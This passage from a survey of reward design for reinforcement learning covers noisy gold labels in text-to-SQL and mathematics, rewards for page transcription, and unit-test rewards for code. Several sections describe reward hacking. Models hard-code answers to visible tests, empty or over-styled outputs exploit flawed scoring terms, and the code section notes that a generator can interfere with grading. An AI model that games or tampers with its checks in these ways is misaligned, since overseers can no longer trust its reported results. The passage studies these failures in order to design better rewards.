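The test questions have similar faults. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8 percent of the 498 distinct questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of the development questions. They then corrected 48 items in a random sample of 100 development questions and retested 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh. With only 100 questions, chance could explain some of the smaller changes, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of 19 points. Five of the CHESS answers newly marked correct had failed before only because the annotators had left `DISTINCT` out of the gold queries.

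The studies that compared execution rewards against partial credit measured differences of one or two points on BIRD's development questions. Differences that small are weak evidence of which reward produces more correct answers, because the gold queries are so unreliable.

### Training on the original and the corrected data

Zhu and colleagues trained Kimi-K2.6 on each version of the training data and tested it on two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. Arcwise-Plat-SQL corrects only the gold queries, while Arcwise-Plat-Full also corrects the questions and notes. The table shows the change in accuracy from before training, in percentage points.

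| Training | Arcwise-Plat-SQL | Arcwise-Plat-Full |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, revised reward | −7.0 | −5.0 |
| Corrected data, execution reward | +7.2 | +5.0 |
| Corrected data, revised reward | +10.0 | +8.8 |

Correcting the data helped much more than revising the reward. The revised reward's equivalence checker and process penalties together added 2.8 and 3.8 points. Training on the original data made the model worse, even though that set had 3.8 times as many items as the corrected one and the run used the revised reward.

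A model trained on uncorrected data also seems to have learned the annotators' habits. It used `DISTINCT` properly in only 5 of 30 problems that required it.

The same research group helped correct both the training data and the test sets, so training on BIRD-Platinum might partly teach the test's conventions, such as how to treat ties. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a second experiment also found gains on Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark from a different team. Zhu and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-235B, with the plain execution reward on either the original or the corrected data. The model trained on the corrected data scored 16.1 and 11.0 points higher on the two Arcwise sets, and 11.8 and 14.0 points higher on two versions of Spider 2.0.

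Earlier systems such as Arctic and Reasoning-SQL nevertheless improved after training on BIRD's original data. They started from weaker models, which had more to learn, and their developers tested them on uncorrected questions, where copying an annotator's habit can raise the score. Either difference could explain why they improved.

With one query per question, the final model scored 91.4 percent on Arcwise-Plat-SQL and 93.8 percent on Arcwise-Plat-Full. The best earlier open-source system, which runs GPT-5.2 through several stages, scored 82.9 and 88.2 percent. A majority vote among 16 queries raised the final model's scores to 93.0 and 94.2 percent.

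Zhu and colleagues describe this as human-level accuracy, but the human score of 92.96 percent comes from BIRD's hidden test set, which has different questions. They use that score as a proxy and give no human score for the corrected sets. People might score higher on the corrected sets because faulty gold queries would no longer count against them, or lower if they had benefited from sharing the annotators' assumptions.

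### Why wrong labels sometimes seem harmless

Other experiments had suggested that reinforcement learning barely depends on correct labels. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and replaced the usual reward with worse ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
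|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model itself often gave | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse. Even for Qwen, correct labels were clearly better on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, where the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

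Shao and colleagues argue that this happened because training strengthened a useful habit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its solutions, though it couldn't run the code. It got 61 percent of those solutions right, compared with 28 percent of the rest. All the rewards made the habit more common at first, and under the spurious ones the share of solutions containing code reached about 90 percent or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4 percent without training.

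Random rewards can reinforce what a model already does because GRPO limits how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 before upward pushes stopped counting, which is impossible. Downward pushes stop counting once the probability falls below 0.72. Random rewards therefore tend to favour tokens that are already likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others. A similar doubt about whether a model had learned anything from its reward arose in 2019, when a constant reward seemed to improve a translation model.

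This explanation is disputed. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) reproduces the contrast between Qwen and Llama but attributes it to test problems in Qwen's training data. The main evidence, reported in Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of MATH-500 problems exactly 54.6 percent of the time when given the first 60 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that spurious rewards trigger recall of stored answers. Under either explanation, the gains come from something the model had before training, and Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

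### Removing the right answers from the wrong labels

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, offer a different explanation for the result with wrong answers. They checked 20 of Shao and colleagues' supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were right. Some of these problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and in others the checking program had failed to recognise the right answer in a different notation.

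They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used a program and a second model to keep only the problems whose labels matched one of those answers. This removed 16.4 percent of the data and left 12,769 problems. Finally, they checked 100 examples manually and found no errors by the second model.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on the remaining wrong labels than after training on correct ones. The gap was 10.0 points on problems from the AIME competition and 8.5 on problems from the AMC competition. Training on wrong labels did no better than training with the format reward. Smaller shares of wrong labels also lowered scores, by an average of 1.5 points when 10 percent of labels were wrong. Five modified training algorithms did not close the gap when half the labels were wrong.

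Zhu and Kang's results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the earlier findings are invalid. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on wrong labels scored 5.0 points lower than the one trained on correct labels. Cleaning the labels widened that gap by about 4 points. Some of the increase may come from longer training, about 600 steps instead of 300, because the run with wrong labels peaked near step 200 and then declined. The model trained on wrong labels still did better than before training when it had one attempt per problem, but worse when it had several.

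Mislabelled answers also cannot explain the result of the coin-toss reward, which used no labels. Zhu and Kang tested random labels, such as an arbitrary whole number as the answer to a problem, and accuracy ended 6.7–27.8 points below that of the starting model. But random labels reward almost only wrong answers, whereas a coin toss rewards right and wrong answers equally often.

Their database experiment is more relevant to structured outputs and avoids the peculiarities of Qwen's mathematics models. They took 600 BIRD training items, corrected 372 of them, and trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and corrected sets. On test questions with corrected answers, models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original set. Both sets contained the same items, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. An algorithm designed to compensate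 for wrong labels did not consistently help, even when it was given the 62 percent error rate.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile these findings with the more optimistic ones by distinguishing random errors from errors that follow the model's own mistakes. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a wrong output earns the reward and ρ⁻ the chance that a right one doesn't. If these chances are the same for all outputs, the average reward for right outputs exceeds that for wrong ones by

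J = (1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺

If a random 40 percent of rewards are reversed, J is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The signal is weaker, but correct outputs still receive higher rewards on average. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 after training with the rewards for 40 percent of questions reversed, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. The formula is only a rough guide, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

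Errors in gold queries tend to be concentrated in certain kinds of query. If most of a dataset's gold queries are right, but 60 percent of those that need `DISTINCT` lack it, then on these questions a query with `DISTINCT` earns the reward 40 percent of the time and one without it 60 percent. J for these questions is −0.2, so training favours the mistake, whatever the error rate elsewhere. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were also systematic, because they were answers the model already tended to give. The model earned about two and a half times as much reward on them as on correct labels.

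### Questions with more than one valid reading

Correcting gold queries doesn't help when a question has several reasonable meanings. Zhu and colleagues examined 64 failures that remained after training and majority voting, and judged that in 44 (69 percent) the model had chosen a valid reading that differed from the gold query's.

| Question | Gold query | Model's query |
|---|---|---|
| Fresno schools | Schools in Fresno County | Schools in the city of Fresno |
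| Single-bonded molecules | At least one single bond | Only single bonds |
| Posts tagged "humor" | No other tags | Other tags allowed |
| Recorded lap time | Milliseconds | Minutes and seconds |

The remaining 20 were real mistakes, and in 12 the model had left out a filter that the database required, such as one that excludes rows for school districts. If we accept this classification and count the valid readings as correct, accuracy would be about 98 percent on both test sets. That figure may be too high, because two of the researchers made these judgments about their own model. But ambiguity clearly remained after expert correction, since it accounted for 20 of the 30 failures on Arcwise-Plat-Full, where experts had revised the questions too.

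A reward built on one gold query treats other readings of a question as errors. If four of eight sampled queries use Fresno County and four use the city, the first four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training then teaches the generator the annotator's reading, and a user who means the city gets worse results. An equivalence checker can confirm that the two queries differ, but not which one the user meant. The same limitation affected mathematics, where Zhu and Kang found that the answer key lacked valid answers for 9 percent of the problems in the supposedly wrong dataset.

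Developers can reduce the problem before training by rewriting ambiguous questions so that they have one meaning, which was part of the BIRD-Platinum checklist. They can also change how the reward compares results. For a question that asks for any two papers by an author, Zhu and colleagues made the gold query return all the author's papers and accepted any two of them. Where a question has distinct readings, as with Fresno, developers could write a gold query for each and reward a match with any of them. This would avoid penalizing a reasonable interpretation, but a generator that must answer immediately could still pick one the user didn't intend.

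## Page transcription: edit distance, unit tests and a reward with 34 parts

A page transcriber takes an image of a page, such as a scan or a page of a PDF, and writes its contents as structured text. The output is usually Markdown, a light markup for headings, lists and bold type, with tables in HTML and formulas in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. A page can have more than one correct transcription. Whoever writes the gold transcription must decide whether a figure's caption comes before or after the paragraph beside it and which of several LaTeX spellings to use for a fraction, and often either choice is fine.

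Other differences do harm. Search tools and AI agents usually read only the transcription, so they can't correct its mistakes. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a value under the wrong column header, which later leads to a wrong answer even though the table still looks well formed. A good reward would penalize only the harmful differences.

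### Edit distance and the moved caption

The traditional score for a transcription is based on edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. For an output y and a gold transcription y*, the similarity is

S = 1 − EditDist(y, y*) / max(|y|, |y*|)

where |y| is the length of the text. Scorers normally count characters, but counting words keeps an example short. Suppose a page has a sentence of 12 words followed by a caption of four:

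```
In September the shop sold goods worth 240 dollars to one customer
Figure 1: Monthly sales
```

| Output | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Caption before the sentence | 8 | 0.50 |
| Caption inside the sentence, before "one customer" | 4 | 0.75 |
| "840 dollars" instead of "240 dollars" | 1 | 0.94 |

Moving the caption to the front takes eight edits, because four words have to be deleted from one place and inserted in another. That output is the only harmless one, but it has the lowest score, and the output with the false sales figure has the highest. On a full page of 3,000 characters, a wrong digit would lower the similarity by only 0.0003. GRPO would still favour the right digit if two sampled outputs were otherwise identical, but almost any difference in layout would outweigh the digit.

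*Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) describes the same fault with a floating caption and a related one with formulas. The LaTeX codes `\frac{a}{b}` and `a \over b` draw the same fraction but share few characters. A formula with one wrong symbol can therefore be closer in edit distance to the gold code than a correct formula in a different notation.

### Unit tests on synthetic pages

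Poznanski and colleagues, who work at the Allen Institute for AI, used pass-or-fail checks instead. Programmers call such checks unit tests. Their transcriber, olmOCR 2, appeared in October 2025, and its tests check facts of these kinds:

- A phrase appears in the output, or does not appear.
- One passage comes before another.
- A table cell has the right neighbour or header.
- A formula looks the same as the gold formula when a program draws both.
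- The output contains no long repetitions and no characters from an unexpected script.

Three tests would be enough for the shop's page. They would check that the output contains "worth 240 dollars", "to one customer" and "Monthly sales". The output that begins with the caption passes all three and earns 1. The other two outputs each fail one test and earn 0.67.

The team had spent hours writing and checking tests by hand for its benchmark, olmOCR-bench, so it automated the work for training. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, describes the layout of a real page and writes HTML that imitates the page. It then compares a rendering of the HTML with the original page and improves the code. The final rendering becomes the training image, and a program derives the tests from the HTML. If Claude misreads a number on the real page, the training image contains the same wrong number, so the tests still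 match it. This avoids the kind of annotation error that affects BIRD's gold queries. Each page costs about 12 cents, and the training set has 2,186 pages with 30,381 tests, or about 14 per page.

The 7-billion-parameter model had already been trained on about 268,000 transcribed pages. During GRPO training, it transcribed each synthetic page 28 times, and the main reward was the share of tests that each transcription passed. It received smaller rewards for ending its output properly and for stating facts such as the page's language at the top. Poznanski and colleagues repeated the training six times and averaged the parameters of the six models.

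| olmOCR-bench | Before unit-test training | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in recent papers | 70.8 | 83.0 |
| Tables | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| Pages with several columns | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| All categories | 78.3 | 82.4 |

Averaging the models may account for part of the gain. The improvement is still good evidence that the tests carry over to real pages, because the benchmark uses real pages and tests that people had checked.

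### What the tests leave out

About 14 tests cannot cover every sentence on a page, and some tests depend on a choice about what a transcription is for. The tests for page headers and footers reward leaving them out, since many users don't want a page number in the middle of running text. In *LightOnOCR*, Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026) wanted to transcribe everything on the page, and they point out that an empty output gets a perfect score on those tests. They reversed the header and footer tests in their reward, added checks for repetition and broken formulas, and trained two generations of a small transcriber. The distances in this table come from another benchmark, OmniDocBench, and lower is better. The olmOCR-bench scores exclude headers and footers.

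| Model, before and after unit-test training | olmOCR-bench | Distance, English text | Distance, reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 76.1 → 77.7 | 0.090 → 0.267 | 0.098 → 0.061 |
| Second generation | 81.8 → 83.2 | 0.059 → 0.082 | 0.060 → 0.050 |

Both models passed more tests and put passages in a better order, but their text moved further from the gold text. Some of this increase in distance may be harmless, because edit distance is sensitive to formatting conventions and the reversed tests encourage text that may not match another benchmark's gold text. The models may also have become less accurate on text that no test checked. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, but the threefold increase in the first model's distance is large enough to investigate.

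A reward can include every evaluation measure and still leave one of them almost unchanged. In *TEXOCR*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to turn scientific papers into LaTeX code that compiles, meaning that a program can build the document from it without errors. They rewrote all nine of their evaluation measures as unit tests and used these tests as the reward. The average score rose from 70.0 to 75.0, but the share of documents that compiled rose only from 44.3 to 45.2 percent. The untrained model had reached 57.4 percent, so the earlier imitation training had lowered the share, and training with the reward did not restore it.

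One likely reason is that the reward scored single pages, while the evaluation compiled whole documents, where one faulty page can make the whole document fail. The benchmark's documents average about seven pages. If errors on different pages were independent, a success rate of 45 percent for documents would correspond to 89 percent for pages. Most sampled pages would then already pass the compilation test, so the test would provide little training signal.

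### A separate measure for each element

A developer can choose a better continuous score for each kind of content instead of replacing continuous scores with tests. For tables, the usual choice is tree edit distance, which treats the table as a tree with rows as branches and cells as leaves. Adding or removing a node adds 1 to the distance, and changing a cell's text adds the edit distance between the two texts divided by the length of the longer one. The score is 1 minus the distance per node, as in the TreeSim reward for XML, except that the text of the cells also counts.

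*DocPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared tree edit distance with ordinary edit distance as a reward for transcribing tables. Its tree edit distance penalized structural errors twice as heavily as wrong text, since one missing column span can shift a whole row. On OmniDocBench's tables, the model scored 89.30 before reinforcement learning, 90.05 after training with ordinary edit distance and 91.70 after training with tree edit distance. For formulas, code that didn't compile received no reward, and a language model judged whether code that did compile meant the same as the gold formula. This reward raised the score on a set of difficult formulas from 86.69 to 87.69, whereas an edit-distance reward lowered it to 85.89.

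They also raised the score to a power that grows from 1 towards 9 during training, to separate good outputs, which score almost the same on all these similarity measures. In a group with scores of 0.5, 0.98 and 0.99, the gap between the best two is 2 percent of the group's range. After raising each score to the ninth power, it is 9 percent. The power changes the relative sizes of the gaps, whereas GRPO would cancel a constant factor. With this change, the table score rose further, from 91.70 to 93.01.

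Tree edit distance still treats all cells alike. A table with the headers Item, 2022 and 2023 above three rows of figures has 17 nodes: the table, four rows and 12 cells. If an output swaps the two years, every figure is under the wrong year. But each of those two headers has only one wrong character out of four, so the total cost is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/17 = 0.97.

The measure can also be too strict. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *HunyuanOCR-1.5* that it penalises equivalent formulas inside cells if they are written differently, because it compares their characters. When a model transcribes a chart as a table of values, the order of the rows and columns usually doesn't matter, and swapping rows and columns still expresses the same chart. They therefore use a measure that ignores order for charts.

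*Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of separate measures most broadly. Infinity-Parser2, released in May 2026, trained on eight kinds of task at once, with each task rewarded by the measure that people use to evaluate it. The reward is tree edit similarity for tables, a comparison of rendered images for formulas, and a chemical similarity score for diagrams of molecules. For full pages, it is 0.7 times the edit similarity of the text plus 0.3 times a score for locating the elements. The location score compares the area that each type of element covers in the output and in the gold layout, so it makes no difference whether the model draws one box around two paragraphs or a box around each.

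Huang and colleagues tested the reward for full pages separately, on the smaller of their two models.

| Reward | olmOCR-bench | Edit distance, English | Edit distance, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 81.4 | 0.118 | 0.157 |
| Edit similarity | 83.4 | 0.129 | 0.156 |
| Edit similarity and location | 83.8 | 0.122 | 0.144 |

Training for edit similarity made the model pass more unit tests but slightly increased its edit distance on English pages. The distance OmniDocBench reports differs slightly from the one used in training, since it averages separate distances for text, formulas, tables and reading order. Adding the location score improved the text as well, perhaps because a model that finds the elements correctly also reads them in a better order.

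Training on all eight tasks together brought mostly small gains over imitation. The larger, 35-billion-parameter model went from 86.7 to 87.6 on olmOCR-bench. But its score for turning charts into tables fell from 88.43 to 86.50, even though the reward for that task was the evaluation measure itself. The smaller model got worse at molecules in the same way. When several tasks share one model, improving performance on some can reduce it on others, even if each reward matches its measure perfectly.

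Huang and colleagues write that computing every reward with a fixed program "structurally limits reward hacking". A fixed program can't become outdated, as RIVAL's learned reward model did when its translator changed, but it can still contain loopholes. For example, a fixed program gave points to the medal queries that returned every column.

### Thirty-four terms in one reward

OCRia-1, a 4-billion-parameter model that Rangapur and colleagues presented in October 2026, was trained with a reward that combines nearly all of these scores. The reward has 34 terms, 12 of which are penalties. The model first learned from 100,979 transcribed pages, then trained with GRPO on 11,234 pages, sampling 12 outputs for each page.

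| Part of the reward | Examples of terms |
|---|---|
| Whole page | Share of benchmark tests passed; edit similarity of the plain text |
| Tables | Tree edit similarity; the table measure of the benchmark ParseBench; penalty for merging or splitting tables |
| Charts | Share of values under the right row and column headers |
| Formatting and other content | Bold and italic type; formulas; headers and footers |
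| Position on the page | Regions and their boxes |
| General checks | Reading order; penalties for repetition, excess length and unfinished tables |

The chart term corrects the weakness in tree edit distance. If an output swaps the years above a chart's values, none of the values has the right headers, so the term is 0.

The terms belong to 16 groups, which the developers call panels. Let sₖ be the value of term k if it is a score and pₖ its value if it is a penalty, both between 0 and 1. The term contributes cₖ = wₖsₖ or cₖ = −wₖpₖ, where wₖ is its weight. The reward for an output is

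R = Σⱼ (ωⱼ / Σₗ ωₗ) · Σₖ gₖcₖ

where ωⱼ is the weight of panel j and the inner sum covers the terms in that panel. The factor gₖ reduces seven of the content scores when the output has an implausible length or repeats itself. It falls to 0 if the output is about four times as long as the gold transcription and to 0.3 if it is only a fifth as long. For all other terms it is 1. Rangapur and colleagues changed the weights from run to run and don't publish them, and they switched one table term off, so nobody else can recompute the reward exactly.

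The reward also depends on the gold transcriptions, most of which were written by models. For half of the pages, the model that wrote the transcription saw only the image. Some of the transcriptions certainly contain errors. In one experiment, the developers set aside 6,096 pages on which eight sampled outputs agreed, and they judged the gold transcription suspect on 168 of them.

### Testing the terms on made-up answers

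Before training, the team ran each term on answers constructed for the purpose, including empty and scrambled ones. The tests led to three rules for writing a term:

- A term with nothing to compare must return 0. Some terms had returned a middle score instead, and an empty answer received a quarter of the summed score.
- A check on order must require content. An empty list contains nothing out of order, so it had counted as well ordered.
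- A check on counts or labels must require the right positions. Otherwise an answer with every element in the wrong place scores well.

GRPO cancels any amount that all outputs share, but the middle score does harm when it depends on the output. If a page has a table and a term returns 0.5 for "nothing to compare", an output that leaves the table out scores higher on that term than one that attempts it and scores 0.2. Training would then teach the model to skip difficult tables.

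The penalties follow similar reasoning. If the penalty applied only to tables without a closing tag, a model would lose less reward by omitting a long table than by running out of space while writing it. The penalty therefore also applies when the output has far fewer table rows than the gold transcription. Short outputs have no direct penalty, because such a penalty could give an empty page a higher reward than half a page.

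The formatting score needed a penalty for a different reason. It measures only recall, the share of the page's bold or italic passages that the output marks correctly. On a page with two bold phrases, an output that marks one of them scores 0.5, while an output that puts every line in bold scores 1. Rangapur and colleagues added a penalty for outputs with more styling than the page contains. ParseBench's formatting tests also measure only recall, so the reward is deliberately stricter than the evaluation measure in this respect.

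### When one term drowns out another

Reward terms that are sound individually can still combine badly. Within ten steps of one training run, formatting had become the largest influence on the ranking of outputs. The table term's influence fell by half, and the table scores got worse. This happened because GRPO responds only to differences in reward within a group of outputs, so a term's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight.

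Suppose the table term has a weight of 0.5 and the formatting term a weight of 0.1.

| Output | Table score | Formatting score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

B wins, even though its table is worse and tables have five times the weight, because the formatting scores differ ten times as much as the table scores. When the reward was divided into panels, giving the formula term its own panel unexpectedly cut its effective weight to a quarter, because the panel weights must add up to a fixed total.

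Other researchers had proposed dividing each term by its own standard deviation within the group, so that all terms vary equally. When the team tried this in another run, the model stopped writing formatting marks, its formatting score collapsed and its overall score fell. The problem was caused by penalties that are usually zero. If one output among 12 receives a penalty of 0.01 and the others none, dividing by the standard deviation puts that output 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, the same as for a penalty of 1. A small penalty for too much bold type therefore had as much influence as the scores it was meant to protect, and the model could most reliably avoid it by using no bold type.

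The final model uses weights that the developers tuned by hand, together with a rule that multiplies a panel's weight by

min(1, max(0.3, S/0.05))

where S is a running average of the panel's standard deviation within groups. Rangapur and colleagues write that this lets rarer page elements keep contributing to training. By the formula, however, a panel that varies little loses up to 70 percent of its weight. In the example above, the table scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, so their weight would fall to 0.2, while the formatting weight would stay the same. The developers can exempt a panel when they think the model is stuck on it, but the rule alone would have made the first failure worse. The hand-tuned weights must have done most of the balancing. So did a last step outside the reward, in which the team trained several versions with different strengths and averaged their parameters.

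They also developed a normalisation that leaves out the penalties, but have so far tested it only on stored outputs. If all 12 outputs get a chart wrong in the same way, no weighting can help, because there is no difference between them to reinforce.

### How much the benchmarks prove

OCRia-1's largest lead is on ParseBench, a benchmark of business documents. Three of OCRia-1's developers also helped create ParseBench, and the model's reward includes ParseBench's measure for tables and uses its rules for charts. The other benchmarks are therefore an important check on this lead.

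| Benchmark | OCRia-1 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| ParseBench, average of four parts | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| PulseBench-Tab, tables in nine languages | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| fr-bench-pdf2md, difficult French pages | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| olmOCR-bench, tables and formulas only | 90.5 | 90.2 |
| olmOCR-bench, all categories, published scores of other systems | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| olmOCR-bench, all categories, mostly rerun at one image size | 83.5 | 83.2 |

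The ParseBench average leaves out the benchmark's fifth part, which tests locating elements on the page, because OCRia-1 doesn't produce boxes. The main comparison of the four benchmarks uses only the table and formula categories of olmOCR-bench, where OCRia-1 is slightly ahead. On the official olmOCR-bench average, which covers all categories, three other systems have higher published scores, led by Infinity-Parser2 with 87.6. Most of OCRia-1's deficit comes from headers and footers (81.4 compared with 95.8) and old scans (48.9 compared with 58.2).

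When the team ran six of the other systems itself, they scored 1.8 to 5.7 points below their published figures, and OCRia-1 came out 0.3 points ahead. That lead is too small to mean much, because other teams report a margin of error of about one point on this benchmark. Rangapur and colleagues also found that sharper page images alone raised their model's score by 2.4 points.

The overlap between reward and benchmark nevertheless explains at most a third of the model's 0.12 lead on ParseBench. A model trained only by imitation, on 30,000 of the pages, already scored 0.83. Reinforcement learning, the remaining 71,000 pages and the averaging of several versions added a combined 0.04. The developers mainly credit their training data, but they also used evaluation results to decide which kinds of pages to add to it.

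OCRia-1's lead extends beyond ParseBench to different degrees for different types of content. For tables, it is 0.03 ahead on ParseBench and 0.02 ahead on PulseBench-Tab, so its advantage seems general. For charts, it leads by 0.19 on ParseBench, and the nearest independent evidence is the graphics category of the French benchmark, where it scored 78.5 and the next system 72.8. For formatting, the only evidence is its 0.15 lead on ParseBench, because none of the other benchmarks tests bold and italic type directly. An output can also pass ParseBench's formatting tests by styling too much text.

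Some of the failures are not real errors. OCRia-1 failed 440 of olmOCR-bench's tests on formulas from recent papers, but 143 of those formulas looked the same as the gold ones when drawn. The model had used a form of LaTeX that the test did not expect. Counting these as correct would raise its score in that category from 85.0 to 89.9 and its overall average by about 0.6 points. Rangapur and colleagues give this correction only for their own model, and other systems might gain from it too. ParseBench is similarly strict about charts with no printed values. On one bar chart, it counted the model's readings of 58 and 98 as misses because the gold values were 60 and 100.

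## Computer programs rewarded for passing tests

Software developers used unit tests long before anyone applied them to transcribed pages. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A program generator can therefore earn a reward for what its code does, whether or not the code resembles a gold program.

Suppose the shop wants a function that returns the day's largest transaction, where refunds count as negative amounts. Program A is the gold program.

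```
A:  def largest(amounts):
        best = amounts[0]
        for a in amounts:
            if a > best:
                best = a
        return best

B:  def largest(amounts):
        return max(amounts)

C:  def largest(amounts):
        best = 0
        for a in amounts:
            if a > best:
                best = a
        return best
```

B is correct but shares little text with A. C differs from A only in its starting value, and it is wrong.

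| Test | Input | Expected | C returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 150, 60, 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 150, 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | −20, −5 | −5 | 0 |

C passes three tests and fails the fourth, which covers a day with only refunds. Any score based on similarity to A would rank C above B, while the four tests together rank them correctly. If the developer had written only the first three tests, C would have earned the full reward.

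### CodeRL and the first test rewards for Python

Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, brought test rewards to general-purpose programming. Earlier reinforcement learning for programs had mostly used small specialised languages, such as the queries in Seq2SQL. They cite several studies that found very little correlation between a program's textual similarity to a gold program and its correctness. Their reward had four levels:

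- −1 if the program does not compile
- −0.6 if it crashes when it runs
- −0.3 if it fails any test
- +1 if it passes every test

They subtracted the reward of the program that the model wrote when it always chose the most likely token. A second, smaller network called a critic learned to predict the test outcome, and its predictions determined how much each token contributed to the update. The main model had 770 million parameters and had already trained on gold programs. The table shows how many of the 5,000 test problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems, the main model solved when it wrote one program per problem.

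| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Gold programs | 75 |
| Test rewards | 82 |
| Gold programs and test rewards | 110 |
| Gold programs and test rewards, without the critic's token weights | 81 |

The full method solved only ten more problems than the model it started from. It beat the other kinds of further training by more, because they all made the model worse. So CodeRL showed that test rewards could help, but only when combined with gold programs and a way of dividing credit among tokens.

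Test rewards have since become a standard part of training large models to write programs. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) write in *HARDTESTGEN* that models trained with automatically checked rewards were approaching the best human contestants in mathematics and programming olympiads.

### Three kinds of undeserved pass

C is a genuine but incorrect attempt at the task. It would pass the first three tests because none of them contains a day of refunds.

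A generator can also write code to fit tests it has seen. A function that returns 240 for a list of four amounts, 60 for a list of one and 150 for a list of two would pass the first three tests without comparing any amounts. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, includes three tests in each prompt, which Le and colleagues thought might very occasionally encourage a model to hard-code the answers.

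Finally, a generator with enough access to its environment can interfere with the grading itself, and then a pass is no evidence that the program works.

Hiding the tests makes it harder to fit code to them, but it does not expose an honest mistake unless a hidden test covers the case where it occurs. Test 4 catches both the mistake and the hard-coded function, which returns 150 for the two refunds. Better tests cannot prevent interference, because the generator can interfere with good tests as well as bad ones.

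### Building tests that wrong programs fail

Undeserved passes are common on older test sets. He and colleagues report that 60 percent of the programs that pass APPS's tests are wrong. In CodeContests, another collection, 46 percent of passing programs use correct logic but are too slow to pass the tests that people wrote for the original competitions. Those official tests are usually secret, so He and colleagues developed a method for making new ones, HardTestGen:

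1. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly.
2. It writes a program that generates larger random inputs. If the answers fall into categories, such as yes and no, it writes a generator for each category so that the tests cover all of them.
3. It describes some plausible but flawed solutions and writes generators for inputs that would make them fail or run too slowly.
4. Another program removes inputs that break the rules of the problem.
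5. Up to eight human-written solutions compute the expected outputs. The method accepts the outputs if two solutions agree on more than 90 percent of the inputs.

About a quarter of the problems have more than one valid output, so GPT-4o also writes a program to check whether two outputs are equivalent. The resulting dataset, HardTests, covers 26,600 problems. Making the tests costs about 23 cents per problem.

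One example shows why large inputs matter. The task is to add up the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. A fast solution uses the identity

Σ_{i<j} aᵢaⱼ = ½ [(Σᵢ aᵢ)² − Σᵢ aᵢ²]

For the list 1, 2, 3, both sides equal 11. Computing the right-hand side takes only one pass through the list. A program written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model instead multiplied every pair, which takes about 20 billion multiplications for the longest lists. The program passed the tests with small inputs in TACO, an older collection of programming problems (unrelated to the tool-calling method of the same name), but failed the tests with larger inputs in HardTests.

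He and colleagues compared the two sets of tests using the competitions' official verdicts. Precision is the share of passing programs that are correct; the rest are false positives, which earn reward despite being wrong. Recall is the share of correct programs that pass. The averages weight four difficulty levels equally.

| Who wrote the programs | Precision: TACO | Precision: HardTests | Recall: TACO | Recall: HardTests |
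|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 61.0% | 79.2% | 79.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 70.2% | 81.5% | 78.9% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 93.2% | 75.4% | 96.5% |
| People | 81.5% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 93.0% |

The difference is greatest for the smallest model on the hardest problems, where precision rises from 17.8 percent with TACO's tests to 55.9 percent with HardTests, and recall rises from 90 to 95 percent. For every 100 correct programs, TACO's tests would pass 90 correct programs and about 415 wrong ones, while HardTests would pass 95 correct ones and about 75 wrong ones. HardTests thus reduces the number of wrong programs that pass by about four fifths, but 44 percent of the programs that pass are still wrong.

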